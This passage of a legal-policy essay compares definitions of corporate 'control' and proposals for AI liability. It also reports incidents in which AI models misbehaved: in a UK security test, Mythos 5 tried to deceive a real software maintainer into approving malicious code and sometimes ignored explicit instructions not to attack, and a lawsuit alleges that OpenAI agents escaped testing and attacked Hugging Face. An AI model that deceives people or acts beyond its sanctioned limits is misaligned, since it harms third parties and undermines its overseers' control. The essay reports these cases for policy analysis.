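| UK material influence | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | No | No |
| Liability for L's cartel | Yes? | No? | No? | Yes | No | No? | No |
| US foreign-investment test | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| IFRS 10 | Yes? | No | No | Yes? (D) | No? (D) | No | No |
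| SB 53 developer | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act provider | No | No? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Manufacturer's control | No | No? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that M gains a veto over releases and everything else stays the same. L depends on releasing models, so the European Commission would probably treat this as a veto over strategy. M would move from "No?" to "Yes?" under EU merger control, and F would have joint control instead of sole control. M's level in the UK would not change, because M already has material influence and still could not determine what L does.

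The same veto could leave L with no controller under IFRS 10. If releasing models is a relevant activity and F's directors need M's agreement to do it, F can no longer direct that activity alone and M can only block it, so F's result would become "No?". A veto that M could use only in an emergency might be protective, and F's result would then stay the same.

M would be more exposed to a cartel fine if it used the veto to influence L's conduct on the market. It would still have no duties under SB 53 or the AI Act, since blocking a release is neither training a model nor placing one on the market. Its position under the Product Liability Directive would not change either.

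If L instead publishes the model's weights, its result under manufacturer's control changes from "Yes" to "Yes?", because L can no longer correct every copy. M's servers are no longer essential, which weakens any argument that L's dependence gives M decisive influence. M still has material influence in the UK through its shares and contracts.

Publishing the weights does not change who the developers and providers are, because L still trained the model and U modified it with enough compute. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. S still has control under American foreign-investment review because of its veto, although L can no longer keep those weights secret from S or anyone else.

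Giving F's own directors the right to halt a training run would change very little, because F already controls L under EU and UK merger law, and probably under IFRS 10. The right would make the "Yes?" in the cartel row more certain, because it would help the Commission prove that F exercised decisive influence, particularly if F used the right or regularly reviewed L's runs.

The right to stop a training run would still not make F a frontier developer in California, because stopping a run is different from initiating one. F would come closer to the definition if L could not start a run without F's approval. The right to stop a run would also not make F a provider or manufacturer, even though F could use it to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

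More results would change if L became insolvent and a court appointed an official to run it. Under IFRS 10, even a majority of the votes gives no power while a court, administrator or liquidator directs the relevant activities, so F would lose control. F would also lose its ability to determine L's strategy, which is the basis of its control in merger law. S's veto would have little value if the official could replace the chief executive, so S's result in the US would probably become "No?". M might gain influence, because the official would need M's servers to keep L's business running.

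L's default could also change who controls the data centre. In one of the IASB's examples, an asset manager directs a portfolio until defaults have used up the shareholders' investment, and a trustee then takes over and follows the lender's instructions. Each side has to assess whose decisions most affect the returns. If B can take over the use of D's machines when L defaults, accountants would have to make a similar assessment, and B would be more likely than before to have control.

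L's insolvency would not change who was liable for an earlier cartel, but the Commission could collect the whole fine from F if it had held F jointly liable. Under the Product Liability Directive, L would remain liable but could pay little. Anyone injured by U's version could still recover from U.

L would also remain a frontier developer under SB 53, because it "has trained" the model. If the official sold the weights, the buyer would not have trained the model and might have no duties under that law. It is uncertain whether a buyer that sells the finished model under its own name would meet the AI Act's test of having developed the model or had it developed. L might still have duties that only the new owner of the weights could perform.

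### The UK security test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran seven models that other organisations had trained. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave them a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs.

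Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

Anthropic and AISI each controlled different parts of the test.

| Part of the test | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
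| Training | Trained Mythos 5 | Had no part in it |
| Filters against cyber misuse | Let AISI run the model without them | Chose to run the test without them |
| Internet access | Apparently did not decide it | Deliberately allowed it |
| Task | Apparently did not set it | Set it, with errors in some runs |
| Limits on conduct | Trained the model's general behaviour | Did not specifically forbid deceiving people or using the open internet beyond the task |
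| Monitoring | Did not detect the incident, on AISI's account | Had general security monitoring, but none built to watch the test live |
| Stopping the runs | Could presumably have withdrawn access | Stopped them within an hour of the alert |

AISI could have prevented all of these actions by keeping the models off the internet. AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

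AISI chose to provide the internet connection, unlike the operator in some other incidents that year. Anthropic found four cases in which an evaluation partner's test environment had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, after the model had been told it had no access. The partner controlled the connection in the sense that it had built the environment, but it had not intended the models to reach real systems.

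Mythos 5's training, as well as the internet connection, seems to have contributed to what it did. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, whereas the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took none in 44 runs. The comparison is imperfect because some runs had a faulty task description that made the exercise appear impossible within its proper limits. But AISI reports that Mythos 5 also exceeded those limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

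*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which AISI's researchers replayed the incident with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. When the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in three of 25 samples.

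The explicit instruction therefore greatly reduced the attacks but did not reliably stop them. An operator would normally give such an instruction at the start of the task, where it might work better than in a summary of earlier work. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's safety training affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct during long tasks, but they say that testing this would require detailed information about the training. AISI could observe and reproduce the behaviour, but it needed Anthropic's help to trace the cause, and only Anthropic could retrain the model.

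Responsibility for the missing filters is harder to separate. Anthropic made it possible to run the model without them, and AISI chose this setup to measure the model's full abilities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the filters in its public counterpart, Fable 5. AISI says the exact configuration it tested is not commercially available.

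Anthropic also has considerable control over whether AISI can test a model before release. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models for the first time. AISI must have obtained access later, because Järviniemi and colleagues include Mythos 5.1 in their experiments.

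The company-control tests do not make AISI responsible for anything here, since it had no stake in Anthropic and did not direct its business. Under SB 53's definition, Anthropic is the developer whoever runs the model. If the EU AI Act's definitions applied to this British test, Anthropic would be the model's provider and AISI would be at least a deployer. Under the Product Liability Directive's definition, Anthropic's consent to running the model without filters would suggest that the model remained within Anthropic's control, although it is doubtful whether a special test configuration is a product on the market.

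If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, a negligence claim against AISI would probably have been about the internet connection, the faulty task and the lack of live monitoring. A claim against Anthropic would have been about the model's training, or the decision to let AISI run the model without filters.

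## What are the arguments for and against each definition?

Merger authorities, foreign-investment reviewers and accountants chose their definitions of control to suit their own work, not to decide who should compensate injured people. Using one of these definitions for AI liability therefore needs a separate justification. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019), written for the European Commission, lists parties who might fairly bear a loss: those whose objectionable behaviour caused it, those who benefited from the activity, those who controlled the risk, and those who could most cheaply have avoided the loss or insured against it. In a group like OpenAI's, these could all be different companies.

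Six questions help to compare the definitions:

1. Does the definition cover whoever could have prevented the harm? *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, in which liability belongs with the party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply.
2. Can an injured person prove that it applies? Even companies in the AI industry see little of the supply chain beyond their own contract partners, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon".
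3. Is it hard to avoid by rewriting a contract or adding a subsidiary?
4. Does it reach someone who can pay?
5. Does it spare investors who only supplied money?
6. Can it cover several parties at once? If several could each reduce the harm, any that faces no liability has less reason to try.

The fourth and fifth questions often conflict, because the party with the most money may have had the least to do with the harm.

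### The three tests of company control

Decisive influence covers a parent company that sets its AI subsidiary's budget, even if nobody at the parent ever wrote anything about safety. Such a parent can prevent harm that the subsidiary's own engineers cannot, for example by paying for another month of safety tests. An injured person could often prove decisive influence from the company's charter, and the parent could not escape the definition by placing another holding company between itself and the subsidiary. The idea is not limited to fines, since the Court of Justice let Sumal rely on the economic unit to claim compensation for overpriced trucks.

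The main objection is that decisive influence concerns a company's commercial strategy. A parent could therefore owe compensation even if it supervised safety carefully, while a cloud supplier that pushed for a reckless release would owe nothing if it could not determine the developer's strategy. Also, a group with a turnover of €50 billion can be fined at most €5 billion for a cartel offence, but compensation for a disaster has no such limit. Some owners might give up their influence to avoid this liability, leaving a developer that nobody supervises.

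Lawmakers could answer part of this objection by letting a parent avoid liability if it proves that it supervised its subsidiary properly, much as Kalintiri suggests for competition law. This would not address the cloud supplier, which would need a different rule.

The American foreign-investment test covers more of the people who might affect safety, such as an investor with a say over technical secrets, and it can cover several of them at once.

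But this broad test would be harsh if used to decide who pays compensation. In the invented case of Lab L, Fund S has control under it because S can veto the dismissal of the chief executive. S would have to help pay for any injury L's model caused, even one unrelated to the chief executive. Akey and Appel's pollution study also gives little reason to think that the broad test would prevent more harm than one requiring actual control.

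A defender of the test could attach lighter duties to it. S might have to tell a regulator about its veto, and if officials had classified S wrongly, it would have done little more than some unnecessary paperwork. Lawmakers could also limit S's liability to harm caused by keeping the chief executive in place, but then liability would depend on control of that decision rather than control of the company.

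IFRS 10 has the advantage that companies already apply it every year and auditors check the result. It is also the best of the three definitions at excluding passive investors, because it doesn't count Amazon's huge gains on Anthropic or Google's large stake as power. It combines power and returns, which is close to the EU experts' later proposal for AI to hold liable whoever controls a risk and benefits from it.

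IFRS 10 allows at most one controller, and sometimes there is none. Two companies that shared power equally would not count as controllers, and neither would a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest. Lawmakers could fix both problems by counting non-financial benefits and treating partners with shared power as joint controllers. But they could then no longer rely on auditors' existing conclusions, which was the main reason for choosing the standard. A court could avoid these problems by treating a parent's consolidation of an AI developer as good evidence of control, but not treating a lack of consolidation as evidence against it.

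### Control of the risk

The EU's experts did not think that "owner", "user" or "keeper" described the right person for new technologies. They preferred "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk connected with a technology's operation and benefits from that operation. There may be two:

- The frontend operator is the person who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it.
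- The backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support.

The owner of a self-driving car is its frontend operator, because the owner decides when and where it goes. The company that keeps updating its maps and software is the backend operator. The experts would impose strict liability on whichever of the two has more control over the risk. They did not base the choice on who benefits more, because benefit is often very hard to measure. They reasoned that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more its updates matter compared with switching it on. They also wanted legislators to specify the liable operator in advance where possible.

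This definition works well for a hosted AI model. A hospital that offers an advice service is the frontend operator, and a developer that keeps updating the model behind it is the backend operator, regardless of who owns either of them. The definition suits training less well. A developer that trains a model, publishes the weights and never touches them again is not continuously defining anything, so an injured person would have to rely on the developer's liability as a producer.

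The experts were also thinking mainly of vehicles, drones and delivery robots in public places. They thought strict liability for operators might be inappropriate for a surgical robot in a hospital, where contracts already protect the patient. Applying their definition to a chatbot or an AI agent extends it well beyond those examples.

Another of their proposals seems better suited to AI partnerships. It applies when several companies jointly supply a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one part of the unit caused the harm in a way that creates liability, but not which part, all the companies that might be responsible should be jointly liable. In the experts' example, a burglar alarm fails to alert the police. The homeowner can sue all three companies that supplied the alarm, the smart-home equipment and the software platform under detailed contracts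 with each other. An ordinary internet provider would not belong to the unit, because the equipment would work with any connection.

Whether companies form a unit depends on joint marketing, technical interdependence and how exclusive the combination is. A developer would probably form a unit with a cloud provider if its models were available only through that provider's cloud and the two companies marketed them jointly. A developer that rented interchangeable machines from several suppliers probably would not form a unit with any of them. The experts feared that without such a rule, companies might split a service into separate components to hide who was responsible.

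### Two operators or one?

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) turned the operator idea into a draft law and asked the Commission to propose it. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft defined control as "any action of an operator that influences the operation of an AI-system", so an owner that did nothing would not have control, however many shareholder votes it held. CFIUS takes the opposite view and counts a power even if it is unused.

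The draft would make operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be presumed to be at fault unless they proved otherwise. A victim could recover full compensation from any one of several operators, who would then divide the cost according to their degree of control. The draft would cap compensation for death or injury at €2 million for each operation of a high-risk system, however many people it harmed.

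The Commission did not adopt this plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have left each country's fault-based rules in place and made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. It later withdrew the proposal (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*), so the EU has no special rule on who must compensate people harmed by an AI system beyond its law on defective products.

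Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, argues that neither plan was right and that joint liability was the main flaw in the Parliament's. Suppose a man with an AI-controlled artificial arm drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or somebody may have maintained it badly. Joint liability doesn't help a court determine which of these happened, and in principle each defendant must be liable for something before it can share liability. If the law made every operator liable regardless of the cause, each would need insurance against the whole accident, and their combined premiums would exceed the cost of the risk.

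Bertolini would instead make a single operator strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems. The operator would generally be the last business to deal with the victim, if it controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service. It would have almost no defences, and compensation would have no ceiling. The operator could cover the cost by insuring itself, raising its prices or suing others in the supply chain. A business that had compensated hundreds of people for the same flaw could combine those losses into one claim against the developer, whom no individual victim could afford to sue.

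This makes the victim's task far easier, but a hospital might have to pay first for a flaw in a model that it could neither inspect nor correct. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while deployers know the use but often have less technical skill, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes pushed responsibility onto users, and that risk management suffers when responsibility is separated from practical control. The hospital could use its right to sue the developer only if its contract left that right intact and it could afford the lawsuit.

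Bertolini argues that liability rules should compensate victims, since reputation and safety regulation do more to prevent accidents. The study finds no evidence that European product liability law has increased investment in safety. The evidence from American polluters suggests that liability can change what companies do, although it concerns pollution rather than defective products. If liability can have this effect, the case for the single-operator rule depends heavily on whether the hospital's claim reaches the developer.

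The study also accepts holding both the provider and the deployer (as the EU AI Act defines them) liable. Bertolini prefers this to choosing one of the two and allows that they might be jointly liable. That would be fairer to the hospital, but it gives up some of the simplicity that was the reason for having a single operator.

### What nuclear law does

International nuclear law is even stricter about limiting liability to a single defendant, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident there, whether or not it was careless. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and countries may limit the amount it owes. The reactor's designers and parts suppliers are exempt, and the operator can recover money from them only in narrow cases, such as when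 a contract expressly allows it.

American law has a similar result but works differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a victim may be able to sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the supplier too. After a very large accident, the owners of other reactors must also contribute to the compensation.

Under channelling, dozens of suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. It also avoids most disputes over control, because the operator is whoever the state has designated or licensed. The following table compares channelling with the other proposals, using the example of a hospital whose advice service, built on a rented model, injures a patient, and assuming that each proposal applies to the service.

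| Proposal | Who must pay the patient | Who may bear the cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019 | The hospital or the developer, whichever has more control over the risk | Others who contributed to the harm |
| European Parliament, 2020 | The hospital, and also the developer unless product liability law already covers it | Each operator, according to its degree of control |
| Bertolini's single operator | The hospital | The developer, if the hospital sues it |
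| Channelling, as in nuclear law | Whichever company holds the licence | Usually nobody else |

A reactor has one site and one licence, but thousands of people may run copies of a published model. Channelling would therefore suit a hosted model better, particularly if its developer needed government approval to release it, as under the MONITOR Act. But it would exempt everyone else from liability, whatever they had done. If Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short, as Suzanne Adams's estate alleges, channelling would protect Microsoft from paying.

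### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whom the government should supervise before any harm occurs. They would regulate large AI developers as companies instead of applying rules to each model above a compute threshold. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

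Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poor sign of what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it had more computing time to work on a question, and the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from thieves, overlook a disloyal employee or quietly abolish its safety committee. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

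They consider the objection that a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as veil piercing and the tests of common control in banking law, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This is persuasive for companies in a single group, but less so for two unrelated companies that each spend $600 million on the same model, because neither controls the other and regulators would have to treat them as acting together. Regulating companies therefore still requires a definition of control or of cooperation.

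Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Supporters of model-based rules would keep more of the existing approach. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered training compute the most suitable measure then available because it can be counted and correlates with capabilities and risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) still finds training compute useful for initial screening, but not for governing what happens after training. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a federal body to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and keep the definition up to date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a threshold could depend on how many commercial users a model has.

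This dispute matters a great deal for accountability because it determines which companies must report on their work. It matters less for compensation, since a person injured by a model has the same claim whether the developer spent $900 million or $1.1 billion.

### Responsibility by layer

Several recent works divide an AI system into layers and focus on who controlled the layer that failed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes holding that party liable. A customer recorded as the owner of the finished system would not be responsible for parts it cannot control, so a developer could not escape liability for a flaw in its model by naming a small customer as the owner.

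*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the process into choosing what the model should optimise, training it, deploying it, using it, and monitoring it afterwards. At every stage somebody makes deliberate choices, and Hilbert would assign responsibility according to how specific those choices were and how foreseeable the harm was. To help divide the cost, Hilbert draws on American environmental law and suggests that each contributor should have to show why it isn't responsible.

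Hilbert lists investors alongside developers at the first stage, choosing what the model should optimise. This makes sense for an investor that insisted on maximising the time users spend with a chatbot. But most investors don't choose the objective, so by Hilbert's principle they should not be responsible. If the law presumed that all contributors were liable, an investor with 1% of the shares would have to prove in every lawsuit that it was not responsible.

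American product liability law starts from a similar position, but only for companies that helped supply the product. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that everyone in the chain of sale is liable to the injured person, and a court then lets them settle who ultimately pays. It adds that the boundaries between the companies' roles are often unclear for general-purpose AI.

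Some harm occurs before any chain of sale exists. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over such a case (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during such experiments and missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

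This case involved no hospital or other deployer, and every layer that mattered seems to have been inside OpenAI. A rule based on layers would make whichever company ran the tests liable, but it would not settle whether the Foundation should also be liable because it appoints that company's board. The complaint begins by treating the two defendants together as "OpenAI".

### A combined rule

Control of an activity and control of an entity could be used together, in this order:

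1. A party is responsible for a decision if it made the decision, ordered it or had to approve it.
2. If that party is a company, the law presumes that any owner with decisive influence over it shares the responsibility.
3. The owner can rebut the presumption by proving that it took reasonable care, for instance by funding adequate tests, asking for the results and acting on them.

Responsibility alone would not establish liability. The injured person would still have to prove whatever else the law required, such as a defect or carelessness, and that this caused the harm.

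To rebut the presumption in competition law, a parent company must prove that its subsidiary acted independently. Here that defence would reward an owner for knowing nothing about the tests, so the rule instead requires the owner to prove that it took care. Courts would have to accept that proof in suitable cases, or this presumption would become as hard to rebut as the one in competition law.

Suppose Lab L cut its safety tests short and released a model that injured someone. L would be responsible for the release. Foundation F appoints all of L's directors, so it would have to show that it had supervised safety properly. Fund S and the cloud company M would owe nothing unless they had taken part in the decision. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's Foundation would be in the same position as F if California proved that the Foundation had decisive influence over the company that ran the tests.

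The presumption would not always produce more money for victims. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI Group, and a disaster that bankrupted the Group would destroy most of that stake's value. Anthropic's trust holds a single share, which carries no financial rights. The presumption also would not have helped Character.AI's injured users recover from Google, which did not own Character.AI. Compulsory insurance would do more for such victims. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered it most suitable where harm is frequent or severe and the operator is unlikely to be able to pay.

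### Who has to prove what

Someone suing over a chatbot can usually show which service they used and what responses they received. They are unlikely to know who approved the model's release, and the accountability horizon suggests that even the developer's business partners may not know. If the injured person had to prove this without help, they would often fail at the first step of the combined rule.

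The experts faced a similar problem with technical evidence. They proposed that producers should equip their systems to keep logs where appropriate, and that failing to keep a log or refusing reasonable access to it should count against the party responsible. Lawmakers could extend this idea to corporate decisions by requiring a developer to record who approved each frontier training run and release, and who had the right to stop it. If the developer could not produce the record, a court could presume that every company in its group that might have made the decision had done so.

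The injured person would then have to prove the harm and its connection to the system, the developer would have to identify who made the decision, and the owner would have to prove that it had taken care. The owner would bear this burden only if the injured person first showed that it had decisive influence, but a charter or public filing would often be enough to show this. A small investor without such influence would not have to prove anything.

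One drawback of this arrangement is that owners would produce a lot of paperwork, some of it useless, to show how careful they had been. A developer might also avoid writing down its employees' doubts about a model in case a court read them later. A duty to record approvals would not solve that problem, because an accurate record of an approval can still leave out the argument that preceded it.

### Would anyone still want a safety veto?

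The first step covers anyone who "had to approve" a decision, so it includes a partner with a veto over releases. The partner could avoid being covered by declining the veto, but that would leave one fewer check on the developer's decisions.

An example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. With a veto, M could insist on better tests, reducing the chance to 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm to $2 million. Suppose also that M must pay half of any damages if it has a veto.

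| When M is liable for half the harm | M's expected cost without a veto | M's expected cost with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it holds a veto | $0 | $1 million |
| Whether or not it holds a veto | $5 million | $1 million |

In the first row, M refuses a veto that would have prevented $8 million of expected harm. In the second row, it would pay up to $4 million for one. A veto is therefore unattractive to a company that would become liable by holding it, but valuable to one that is already liable. Under the combined rule, an owner like F is roughly in the second position, because it faces the presumption anyway and could use a veto to show that it had taken care. M is in the first position, because it has no decisive influence over L.

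This fear may be exaggerated, since the threat of liability for pollution seems to have made American lenders press borrowers to be more careful. But those lenders wanted to make loans and could not easily do so without risking liability, whereas M could give up only its veto and keep its shares, its licence and its cloud contract.

Lawmakers could protect partners whose veto can be used only for safety reasons. Such a veto would not count as decisive influence, and a partner would not be liable just for holding it or using it in good faith. The partner would be liable only if it knew of a serious danger and let a release go ahead anyway. It would lose this protection if it used the veto commercially, for example to delay a product that competed with its own.

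That would remove most of the penalty for having a veto, but it would give the holder a reason not to read the test results. The holder should therefore be protected only if it receives the results and has someone competent review them. M might still decide that this was more trouble than having no veto. A law could require every frontier developer to give a veto to some outside body, but the developer would have to find one willing to hold it.
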